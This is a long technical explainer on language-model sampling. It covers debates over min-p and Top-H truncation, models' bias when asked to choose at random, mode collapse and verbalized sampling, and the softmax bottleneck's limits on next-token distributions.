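Min-p does much better than the alternatives at a temperature of 1.5, but greedy decoding solved 39.35% of the problems, so anyone who only wanted correct answers would not have raised the temperature. On the science questions at temperature 2, min-p scored 26.34% and top-p scored 6.47%, but each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Min-p kept the output coherent enough to contain a valid answer, but this test can't show that it preserved the model's knowledge.

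In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined all the evidence and concluded that it did not support the claims. According to Schaeffer's (2025) blog post of the same title, the work began when a doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to believe that all the methods were roughly equal and that selective reporting could make any of them appear best.

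Their most serious criticism concerned a study in which 54 people rated stories from 1 to 10. The original paper compared min-p with top-p but left out the ratings for full sampling, which were a third of the data. It also pooled every setting into one statistical test. Some of those settings used top-p at 0.1, which removes almost all variety. At temperature 1, stories written with top-p at 0.1 scored 2.40 for diversity, compared with 5.83 for the matching min-p setting.

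Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is strict, and all 12 differences favoured min-p, so the data are compatible with a small advantage, but they don't support the original claim that min-p "consistently" scored higher. Each setting also had only three stories, so a rating may reflect those stories as much as the method.

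Schaeffer and colleagues gave every method the same amount of tuning on the mathematics problems. They ran nine models, in base and post-trained versions, at 31 temperatures, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. They then drew equal numbers of settings at random for each method and compared the best scores. Min-p was no better than the others. In a second run with a different prompt format, it beat the others for two of 12 models.

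A third line of evidence comes from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of creative writing. The original paper reported the better of two min-p results at temperature 1 (a win rate of 52.01%, not 50.14%) and the worse of two top-p results (50.07%, not 50.43%). All four are within about 3.7 points of the 50% baseline, which is the margin of error, so this choice made min-p look better but had little effect on the conclusion. The best min-p result, 56.54% at temperature 1.5, exceeds the baseline by more than the margin, but Nguyen and colleagues also list a run at the same settings with another random seed that scored 52.86%, which is within the margin.

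The original paper also claimed that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, and reviewers cited this figure as evidence of the method's importance. The figure came from a text search with many false matches, and the authors withdrew it.

The revised version of *Turning Up the Heat* responds to several of these points. It adds the missing ratings and defends comparisons at a fixed temperature, arguing that users commonly choose a temperature first. It also cites independent replications, including one by the developers of a rival method, and a second human study, which it says reinforced the findings. Schaeffer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the second study. They found that min-p led only under some conditions, and that its ratings there were lower than at other settings, such as temperature 1.

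The two sides are partly answering different questions. If someone has already chosen a high temperature, the benchmark results favour min-p over top-p by a wide margin. If they can also choose the temperature, there is no good evidence that min-p gives better text than a well-tuned alternative. But Schaeffer and colleagues say more research would be needed to establish that all the methods perform alike.

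### Top-H and the problem of high temperatures

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, also object to min-p because its cutoff takes into account only the top token's probability. Two distributions can have the same top probability while one spreads the rest over a few good candidates and the other over a long tail. Their rule, Top-H, adds tokens in order of probability, from highest to lowest, and stops before the entropy of the kept set exceeds a fraction α of the full distribution's entropy. They set α to 0.4.

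The ideal version would find the set of tokens with the most total probability within the entropy limit. This problem is provably NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Adding tokens in order is a shortcut, and in a test it captured nearly as much probability as an exhaustive search over the top 15 tokens.

If n tokens are equally likely, the entropy limit allows Top-H to keep at most n to the power of 0.4, which is six tokens out of 100 or 15 out of 1,000. Min-p would keep them all. For the flat seven-token distribution above, Top-H keeps two tokens. Some of its resistance to high temperature must therefore come simply from discarding more tokens.

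At temperature 2, Llama 3.1 8B solved 39.35% of school mathematics problems with Top-H, 13.72% with min-p and 2.65% with top-p. The paper's main result is the 25.63-point gap between Top-H and min-p, which the abstract wrongly attributes to creative writing. Phi-3-Mini, another small model, did slightly better with min-p (60.88%) than with Top-H (60.20%) at the same temperature.

The min-p baseline in the Llama comparison is also suspicious. At temperature 1, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report 48.90% for min-p at a fraction of 0.1, while Nguyen and colleagues report 82.18% for the same model, test and setting. The lower score rises to 58.00% at temperature 1.5, although scores usually fall as temperature rises. The two papers may have extracted answers differently, but the size of Top-H's advantage on this model is uncertain until someone explains the 33-point gap.

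In creative writing, the method's win rate was up to 17.11 percentage points higher than min-p's, with GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers had chosen α using prompts from the same collection, which may have favoured their method, while they ran min-p and top-p at fixed settings from the earlier paper. This is the same imbalance in tuning that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. For the Llama model, the method adds only about 1 millisecond per token to the usual 27.

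Newer proposals try to make truncation independent of temperature. In the 2026 conference paper *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues describe top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature and base their own rule on the differences between logits. An earlier method, top-nσ, also works on logits and keeps the same tokens at any temperature. Ding and colleagues object that it relies on statistics from the whole vocabulary, which the long tail of unlikely tokens can distort.

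### What users can still control in 2026

Greedy decoding no longer ruins most short answers. Nguyen and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.91% of school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, compared with 75.21% with full sampling at temperature 1. Truncation also matters little at the low temperatures that suit such problems, because the tail has almost no probability left to remove. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 0.7, full sampling, top-p and min-p (at a fraction of 0.05) scored within half a point of one another.

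Loops remain a concern in longer reasoning. Google warns that low temperatures can cause them in Gemini 3. It gives no measured rate, but the warning shows that the fault Holtzman and colleagues found in a 2019 model has not disappeared. The old advice to lower the temperature for reliable answers can therefore be wrong for a reasoning model. Developers favour different temperatures, and a value that works for one model may not suit another.

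People who run open models can choose any of the common rules, and Transformers, vLLM and SGLang all include min-p. Some commercial models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reject or ignore changes to the sampling settings. The provider can still truncate the distribution on its own servers, so repeated replies from such a model may not reveal the full distribution that the network computed.

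## Asking a model to choose at random

A user may ask a model to pick something at random, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or one of four servers to inspect. The randomness comes from the program that draws each token, but the model has to give each option the requested probability. Current models usually fail at this, even when they describe the requested distribution correctly.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a security game to show how serious the failure can be. A model guards servers A, B, C and D but can inspect only one per request. An attacker watches its choices over time, then attacks one server, and succeeds unless the model inspects that server. The prompt mentioned the attacker and told the model to select each server with equal probability. The researchers sent the prompt 1,024 times in separate calls, so the model never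 saw its earlier choices.

The attacker's best plan is to attack the server that the model inspects least often, which succeeds with probability

1 − min(p(A), p(B), p(C), p(D)).

If every server has a 25% chance of inspection, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. No inspection strategy can do better, because four probabilities that add up to 100% can't all be above 25%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C in 70.0% of calls, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1%, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time. The attacker's success rate would also be 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash. If a guard always inspected C, an attack on any other server would succeed every time, so the models' variation gave almost no protection.

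A real operator could use a random number generator for this choice, but the bias is easier to miss when randomness is only part of a task. For example, when Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question, the correct answer was usually C.

### Testing one choice per call

The main experiments compared 1,024 samples, each from a separate call, with the target distribution. Some targets were uniform, meaning that every value is equally likely. These included digits, colours, letters, the word "yes" in different languages, and decimal numbers within a range. Other targets were Gaussian (bell-shaped). The models came from the Gemini, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families.

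A goodness-of-fit test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing samples at least as far from the target distribution as those observed if the model followed that distribution. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as a failure. For four Qwen and Gemini models on three targets, the p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁴² to less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Qwen3-32B failed as clearly as smaller models did.

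These tests show that a bias exists, but not that it is large. With 1,024 samples, a model would fail the digit test if it picked one digit 14% of the time and the other nine equally often. The patrol results are better evidence of a serious bias, because they show how often the model chose each server.

Some of the favourites were familiar numbers, such as 7 and 42, which may be common in the training data. Others depended on the order of the options. Given the list "left, right, up, down, fire", a model favoured "up". When the researchers changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", it favoured "left" and "right".

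### Why a correct description is not enough

A model can write that each of four servers should have a 25% chance and still give the letters A, B, C and D unequal probabilities when it chooses. Equal probabilities require equal logits for the four letters at the token where the model makes the choice. If the logit for C is 2 higher than the other three, C has a probability of 71%. The statement about equal chances affects the choice only if the network has learned to turn such statements into matching logits.

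Many choices also take more than one token. "Move left" and "move right" start with the same token, so the model chooses between them at the second token. For a decimal number, the model needs the right distribution at every token, given the ones before it.

Reasoning makes the critical token harder to find. If a model writes "I'll pick 7" in its reasoning, 7 is almost certain to be its final answer, so we can learn little about how it chose from the probabilities at the final token. The requested distribution has to come from variation across all the reasoning traces the model might write.

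In one example, a summary of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning correctly gives each digit a one-in-ten chance, then describes the choice of 7 as "random enough for this operation". A summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes an imaginary random number generator that produces 3, but the model answered 8. These are summaries, not the full reasoning, so the summarising could have caused the mismatch.

Turning the reasoning off did not help. When Qwen3-8B had to choose a number from 1 to 100 immediately, it always answered 42.

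### Base models come closer

Without reasoning, the first token of the answer is the choice itself, so its probabilities show the bias directly. Gu and colleagues used this to compare post-trained models with their base models. These are the probabilities, in per cent, that two versions of OLMo 3 7B gave to each digit:

| Version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
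| Base | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Post-trained | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The entropy of the base distribution is 3.27 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten options. After post-training it is 1.46 bits, about the same as choosing uniformly among three digits. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. Its base version gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version put 97% of the probability on two digits.

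Only two pairs of models support this comparison, and people normally use the post-trained ones with reasoning on. But an older paper, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023), found the same effect. It measured the probabilities that LLaMA models assigned to the numbers 0.00 to 0.99. Alpaca 7B, a version of LLaMA 7B trained to follow instructions, was further from uniform than LLaMA 7B itself. Larger models were closer to uniform, as were models given more example numbers in the prompt.

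### Temperature cannot repair the bias

Gu and colleagues varied the temperature of Qwen3 models from 0 to 2, and separately tried a wide range of top-p and top-k settings. No setting passed, and the best result, for a Gaussian target at temperature 1.8, had a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁸.

The OLMo probabilities show why. At temperature 1, the post-trained model is about 3,500 times as likely to choose 3 as 1. At temperature 2 it would be about 59 times as likely, and even at temperature 10 more than twice as likely. High temperatures also flatten the distribution for every other token in the reply. At temperatures between 2.5 and 10, the samples still failed the tests, and the models often didn't put their answer in the required format.

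Truncation makes this bias worse because it removes the options that are already too rare. Top-p at 0.95 would leave the post-trained OLMo model with only 3, 4, 5 and 7.

### Random numbers from outside the model

Models do much better when the prompt supplies the randomness. In one test, each prompt contained a random number between 0 and 1, and the model had to turn it into a sample from the target distribution. Given 0.6394 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by seven, rounded 4.48 down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose the fifth colour, purple. The calculation has one correct answer, so the model doesn't need to spread its probability over the options.

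Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for uniform digits this way, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for a Gaussian. So misunderstanding the target distribution doesn't explain why they fail without a supplied number.

Giving the model a random seed can also work. The researchers gave models a seed and the code for a random number generator, and told them to work through the code by hand. For uniform digits, Qwen3-8B got the same output as the real program 97.5% of the time, but Qwen3-1.7B did so only 21.3% of the time. When the models had to choose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds, so the bias returned.

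A model can fail to choose at random even when it runs code to do so. Gemini models wrote correct Python programs for choosing a digit, but the software that ran the programs kept producing the same results, possibly because it reset the random seed each time. Gemini 3.0 Pro sampled correctly when the prompt told it to set a new seed, for example from the current time, but Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow that instruction.

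### Showing the model its earlier choices

Another approach is to list all previous samples in the prompt. With this history, Gemini 2.5 Pro came reasonably close to a uniform distribution over digits, though models still sampled poorly from Gaussians. But the choices were no longer independent, because the model tended to avoid digits it had just chosen. Showing only the last sample was worse and produced a strong alternating pattern.

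Asking for 1,024 values in a single reply gave a similar trade-off. The overall frequencies were sometimes about right, but in some runs the values repeated every ten samples. A patrol that cycled through A, B, C and D would inspect each server 25% of the time, yet an attacker who noticed the cycle would always succeed. The patrol needs each choice to be unpredictable, which a test of overall frequencies can't check.

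### Fewer kinds of joke and story

The same narrowing affects requests that don't mention chance. Someone who asks several times for a joke about coffee probably wants different jokes, but post-trained models often return near copies. Researchers call this mode collapse, after "mode", the statistical term for the most probable outcome.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 real requests that have many reasonable answers. They sampled 50 replies to each of 100 requests at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9. The average similarity between two replies to the same request was typically above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Different companies' models also produced very similar replies, so switching models may add less variety than users expect.

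Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who rate replies for training. People tend to prefer familiar text, so their ratings may reward a typical reply over an equally good unusual one. The paper writes the reward, apart from a noise term, as

r = r_true + α log π_ref,

where r_true is the real quality of the reply, π_ref is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Substituting this reward into the standard formula for the post-trained model's probability, π ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β), gives

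π ∝ π_ref^γ × exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several replies are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so γ is 2, and three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring and rescaling turns these into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole replies.

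To test the assumption, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. On average, the raters found the more typical reply more helpful, and the estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This supports a positive α, but its size is harder to interpret because the test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. A typical reply may also be clearer, which would be a real advantage rather than a bias.

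Preference ratings can't explain all of the lost diversity. The researchers measured the variety of poems from Tülu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with public versions from each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4% out of a possible 100%. Training on example dialogues reduced the score to 20.8%, and training on preferences then reduced it to 10.8%, so more than half of the variety was lost before the preference stage. The OLMo digits don't fit pure sharpening either. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which keeps their ranking, but the base model's most likely digit was 4, and post-training made 3 about 16 times as likely as 4.

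The format of a conversation may also contribute. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's text from the model's reduce variety, even at high temperatures.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. They argue that the most likely reply to this prompt is a varied list, whereas the most likely reply to the ordinary prompt is one typical joke. In creative writing, the method made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as separate requests for one reply did. On the Tülu poems, it kept the score near 30% through the later stages of training.

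It is less clear that the probabilities matter. The researchers also tested a plain list, which asks for several replies without probabilities:

| Measure | One reply per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, diversity of stories | 19.0% | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4.1, diversity of jokes | 27.0% | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1, valid answers found in 100 replies | 9% | 61% | 66% |
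| Human rating of variety in stories, 1 to 4 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Human rating of variety in jokes, 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The third row comes from 40 questions that each have at least 20 valid answers, such as "Name a US state". For GPT-4.1, the plain list provides most of the gain on all three measures. As in the digit tests, a model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. The main exception is the human ratings of stories, which a different model wrote.

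*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that only asks for all the answers. On simple questions with a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o found 92.8% of the valid answers with the simpler prompt and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. Llama 8B found slightly more with probabilities (93.8%) than without them (92.4%). The evidence for asking for a list is therefore much stronger than the evidence for asking for probabilities.

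Variety can also reduce quality. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4.1's stories scored an average of 59.7 when written separately and 54.5 with verbalized sampling. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores barely changed.

### What the probabilities are supposed to represent

Low variety is a fault in a model that writes jokes, but users may want it in a model that answers factual questions. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that people use language models for three purposes, each of which calls for a different output distribution.

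| Purpose | What the probability of "heads" should match | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text | How often people write "heads" in such a text | Depends on the writers |
| Giving the best answer | Whether "heads" is the best single prediction | 100% |
| Modelling events | How often the coin lands heads | 70% |

The second and third purposes conflict. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that always predicts heads is right 70% of the time. A model that predicts heads in 70% of its replies is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even though its replies match the coin's odds. Training for correct answers therefore pushes the model's replies away from those odds.

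The first purpose can conflict with the third because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green. This is probably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana. If so, even a perfect model of text would give the wrong odds for the colour of a real banana.

They associate pretraining with the first purpose and instruction tuning with the second. They consider it a mistake to read a chat model's token probabilities as its estimate of how likely an event is, because the model was trained to give good replies.

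This doesn't fully explain the patrol failure, because a model can use different distributions for different prompts, and the patrol prompt specified which one to use. A better explanation may be that post-training usually scores replies one at a time. "C" is a good reply to the patrol prompt, and so is each of the other letters. The fault appears only across many replies, so a score for a single reply can't penalise it.

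For the third purpose, Wagner and Abend suggest asking the model to state the probabilities in words. The accuracy of these numbers depends on how well the model can work out odds that its training text may misrepresent. The numbers may not add up to 1, but a program can rescale them and make the draw, so the model no longer needs to produce the right logits.

Verbalized sampling also has the model state probabilities, but with a different target. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states with a probability for each, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. That is the right target for continuing a text, but picking a state with equal chances, or in proportion to population, would require asking for different probabilities.

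## Which next-token distributions a model can produce

A model that can't choose digits with equal probability may have learned the wrong logits, or its output layer may be unable to produce the right ones from any hidden state. The second is possible in principle because the output layer computes tens of thousands of logits from a final hidden state of a few thousand numbers, so it can't produce most distributions over the vocabulary. Researchers disagree about whether this limit matters for real text.

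### The softmax bottleneck theorem

In the toy model of the tea drinker, the two numbers in h determine four logits. The logit for "water" equals the logit for "tea" minus twice the logit for "coffee", and the logit for "ink" equals the logit for "coffee" minus the logit for "tea". A different prompt changes h, but these relations hold for every h.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved a general version. Suppose the hidden state has d numbers and the vocabulary has V tokens. For N different contexts (a context is the text so far), stack the hidden states as the rows of a matrix H and the logits as the rows of a matrix L. Then

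L = HWᵀ.

Each row of L is a weighted sum of the same d vectors, the columns of W. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. L therefore has rank at most d, even with billions of contexts.

The softmax barely changes this. The log-probability of a token is log p(v) = z(v) − log Σ exp(z(u)), and the last term is the same for every token in a row, so it can raise the rank by at most 1. Let A be the matrix of the true log-probabilities, with one row per context. If

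d < rank(A) − 1,

then the model's distribution is wrong for at least one context. The proof lets the hidden states take any values, so adding layers before the output layer or training for longer can't remove the error.

Nobody knows the rank of A for a natural language, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues conjectured that it is high, because the next word depends on the context in many different ways. For example, "north" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely does in a textbook on American history. They also argued that if the rank were low, people could build every meaning by adding and subtracting a few hundred basic ones, and linguists have found no such set. At the time, d was typically a few hundred, while the rank could be as high as the vocabulary size, around 100,000.

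The theorem doesn't specify how large the error is. Suppose each of V contexts has a different most likely token, with a probability of 90%, and the other tokens share the remaining 10% equally. The matrix A then has rank V, so a model with fewer than V − 1 hidden dimensions must get at least one distribution wrong. But it might still give the most likely token in every context exactly 90% and err only in how it divides the rest.

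The theorem also covers only the next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) reports that the logits remain low-dimensional over longer token sequences, which the shape of the output layer alone doesn't guarantee.

### Three tokens on a line, and many on a circle

The smallest example has one hidden dimension and three tokens, "cold", "warm" and "hot", with weights −1, 0 and 1. Their logits are −h, 0 and h, so

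p(warm) = 1 / (1 + exp(h) + exp(−h)).

The two exponentials add up to at least 2, so the probability of "warm" is never above one third. If h is positive, "hot" is more likely than "warm", and "warm" is more likely than "cold". The order reverses if h is negative, so "cold" and "hot" can never both be more likely than "warm".

Suppose the true probabilities are 45% for "cold", 10% for "warm" and 45% for "hot". By symmetry, the best training can do is h = 0, which gives each token a probability of one third. Sampling from this model will produce "warm" more than three times as often as it should.

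A second dimension removes part of the problem, because it lets every token be the most likely one. Any number of tokens can be spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The logit of each token is then the length of h times the cosine of the angle between h and the token. If h points at a token, that token has the largest logit, and making h longer pushes its probability towards 1. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are also enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision. So in theory the bottleneck doesn't affect greedy decoding.

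This holds only in exact arithmetic. With 50,000 tokens on the circle, the logits of the top token and its neighbours differ by about 8 billionths of the length of h. To make the difference 4, h would need a length of about 500 million. At that size, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are 32 apart, so rounding would erase the difference. Real models need more dimensions partly to keep the tokens far enough apart.

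The circle also can't produce every distribution with two peaks. Two neighbouring tokens can tie for the highest logit, but if h points midway between two tokens that aren't neighbours, the tokens between them get higher logits than either.

### Early evidence of harm

Chang and McCallum argued in 2022 that such cases arise with real words. According to Godey and Artzi's summary, they showed that one hidden state can't be close to the vectors of all the plausible next words at once, so the model can't represent some distributions with several peaks.

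For example, suppose the output vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram, so that "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman". Then for every h,

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man).

A sentence that mentions a king and a woman might call for probabilities of 45% each for "king" and "woman" and 5% each for "man" and "queen". If the vectors for these four words form an exact parallelogram, no hidden state can produce this distribution, because the product of the first two probabilities (0.2025) would have to equal the product of the other two (0.0025). If the vectors depart from a parallelogram, a hidden state can use the direction of the departure to raise "king" and "woman" together, although it may need to be very long if the departure is small.

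Some tokens might never rank first, whatever the context. This happens if a token's vector lies inside the region enclosed by the other tokens' vectors, as "warm" lies between "cold" and "hot". Greedy decoding could then never produce that token. In 2022, researchers searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for such tokens. They found none in the language models and some in 13 of the translation models, but these were all rare, noisy tokens. They concluded that most practitioners needn't worry about them.

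The bottleneck could also put unlikely tokens in the wrong order. Truncation rules that use a probability threshold can't fix this, because no threshold removes a bad token while keeping a less probable good one. Finlayson and colleagues showed how to use the matrix W to identify tokens whose probability could be due to the bottleneck.

In the three-token model, training sets h so that the average weight of the tokens matches the average under the true distribution, because otherwise a small change in h would reduce the loss. If h is 1, the model gives "hot" 67%, "warm" 24% and "cold" 9%, and the average weight is 0.575. "Hot" must have a true probability above zero, because it is the only token with a positive weight. "Warm" could have a true probability of zero, because 79% "hot" and 21% "cold" would give the same average. In a large vocabulary, a test of this kind can show that a token's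 true probability is above zero without showing the same for a token to which the model gives a higher probability.

### How many top tokens can have the right probabilities

The strongest reply to these worries is *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026). Basri and Jacobs prove that even with a random output matrix, a model can give the correct probabilities to the m most likely tokens if the rest need not be accurate, and that this holds for rather large values of m. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support this result. They also derive upper limits on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify.

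Large values of m are possible. To give m chosen tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the model needs a hidden state that gives them the logits c + ln p₁, …, c + ln pₘ, for some large constant c. This is a set of m equations with d unknowns. If m is no larger than d and the tokens' vectors are independent, a solution exists, and a standard formula gives the shortest one. The hidden state must also give every other token a much lower logit, which these equations do not guarantee.

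For a random matrix with normally distributed entries, the other logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about c√(m/(d − m)). The largest of V such numbers is typically about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero. The chosen tokens therefore stay on top as long as

m < d / (1 + 2 ln V).

With 4,096 hidden dimensions and 50,000 tokens, m can be about 180. Increasing c then makes the combined probability of all the other tokens as small as desired. This is a simplified estimate, not Basri and Jacobs's bound, but it shows that a model with a random matrix can control the probabilities of far more than two or three tokens.

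A well-designed matrix can do better. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) considered distributions that split all the probability equally among k tokens. They found that a model can represent every such distribution if and only if it has at least 2k hidden dimensions. Strictly, the model can only come as close as desired, because the softmax never gives exactly zero. For k = 1, two dimensions suffice, as on the circle.

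For k = 2, give each token an angle t and the four weights cos t, sin t, cos 2t and sin 2t. For any two tokens with angles a and b, some hidden state produces the logits

z(t) = −C (1 − cos(t − a)) (1 − cos(t − b)),

apart from a constant, which the softmax ignores. This expression is zero at a and b and negative at every other angle, so the two tokens tie for first place wherever they are. Each additional token needs another factor in the product and two more dimensions. A model with 4,096 dimensions could therefore represent any set of up to 2,048 equally likely tokens, if training found a suitable matrix. With random weights and small errors in the hidden states, Zucchet and colleagues still found that the required number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to k, but with a larger multiplier.

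These numbers are large compared with the usual uncertainty about the next token. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 12 for human text, which means the next token was on average about as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely options. But some contexts are far more open. After "My name is", thousands of tokens are reasonable, and a guarantee for the top few hundred doesn't cover the rest.

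A proof that a suitable hidden state exists also doesn't show that a network can compute it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *neural networks learn bloom filters*, raises this objection to a proof that appears to be Basri and Jacobs's. The formula for the hidden state requires inverting a different matrix for each set of tokens, and according to the post, it is implausible that a trained network does this.

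In the same post, a tiny network trained to spread probability evenly over a given set of tokens learned an easier method. It gave each token a random-looking code, a small set of active positions. It then combined the codes of the chosen tokens and gave the highest logit to every token whose code lay entirely within the combination. This method resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set, and it occasionally lets in a wrong token. For example, if the chosen tokens have codes {1, 4} and {2, 4}, a third token with the code {1, 2} also gets the highest logit. The result shows that training can find a practical method in at least one small case, but the post offers no evidence that large language models work this way.

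### The signal lost in training

Godey and Artzi accept that the bottleneck has little effect on what a model can express about its top token, but they argue that it makes the model learn more slowly.

Training adjusts a model using gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the loss. For one context, the gradient for the logits is p − p*, where p is the model's distribution and p* is the distribution of next tokens in the data. This gradient has one entry per token in the vocabulary. The gradient for the hidden state is Wᵀ(p − p*), which has only d entries, and all the earlier layers learn from this shorter vector.

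In the three-token model at h = 0, the gradient for the logits is −0.117 for "cold", 0.233 for "warm" and −0.117 for "hot", so training should lower the logit for "warm" and raise the other two. The gradient for the hidden state is the sum of these values multiplied by the weights −1, 0 and 1, which is exactly zero. The hidden state therefore receives no training signal, although the probabilities are wrong. No better hidden state exists in this model, so no useful signal is lost. Godey and Artzi claim that large models lose most of the signal even when better hidden states do exist.

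Researchers ran 10,000 web documents through models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, and split each logit gradient into the part that reaches the hidden state and the part that the output layer cancels. The cancelled part had 95% to 99% of the gradient's length. Because the two parts are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the surviving part 14% to 31% of the original length, rather than the 1% to 5% that subtraction would give. This agrees with the paper's other measure, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between the full gradient and the surviving part.

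Trained output layers preserve the gradient only about as well as chance would, since 4,096 dimensions chosen at random out of 128,000 would keep about 18% of the length of a random vector. Godey and Artzi found that relatively few directions contain 50% to 70% of the signal, so output layers could in principle preserve much more of it.

The importance of this loss is harder to judge. Training updates the output layer's weights using the full logit gradient, so it doesn't discard the cancelled part completely. Much of the gradient may also be noise, because the data usually include only one of the tokens that could have followed a given context.

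To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All eight had the same layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, but the output layer first mapped this state to D numbers, where D ranged from 32 to 4,096. The model with D = 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with D = 32 reached after all 11 billion, so it learned about 16 times as fast.

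The factor of 16 comes from an extreme comparison, because no one builds a 2-billion-parameter model with only 32 output dimensions. Between D = 2,048 and D = 4,096, the average score on standard tests differed by 0.55 points. The models also ranged from 1.8 to 2.0 billion parameters, though this difference seems too small to explain the gaps. A more serious confound is that a small D limits both which distributions the model can express and how much of the gradient gets through the output layer. The experiment shows that a narrow output layer is harmful, but not how much each limit contributes.

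### The SpamLang test

Godey and Artzi designed an artificial language, SpamLang, to separate them. Each text repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so the model only has to copy the previous token. A small transformer (the usual type of language model) can express this rule for any vocabulary, because it only needs to give one token a probability near 1.

In one experiment, researchers trained models with 576 hidden dimensions and vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabulary none of the learning rates they tried worked properly. When given the symbol "A", a model with a vocabulary of 16,384 symbols repeated it correctly. With 32,768 symbols the model made some errors, and with 65,536 most of its output was wrong.

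Since the models could have expressed the rule, the failure must come from training. But the test doesn't prove that lost gradients caused all of it. Every model trained on the same 41 million tokens, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times with the largest. Godey and Artzi consider 300 occurrences enough for such a simple rule, but a model also has to learn a separate input vector for each symbol. The test would be more convincing if it kept the number of occurrences per symbol fixed.

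Their attempts to fix the problem also failed. One added a penalty when the change in the logits pointed away from the full gradient, another encouraged the columns of the output matrix to be at right angles, and a third sent the training signal back by a different route. All three slowed learning. The methods may have had drawbacks of their own, so these failures don't refute the explanation, but they leave it without direct confirmation.

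### Comparing models with their training data

If the output layer were the main limit on a model's accuracy, even ideal hidden states would give poor predictions. Izzo (2026) tested this in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, using Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. For each of about 84,000 strings, he counted how often each token followed it in the data and compared these frequencies with the models' probabilities. He measured the difference by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and runs from 0 to 1.

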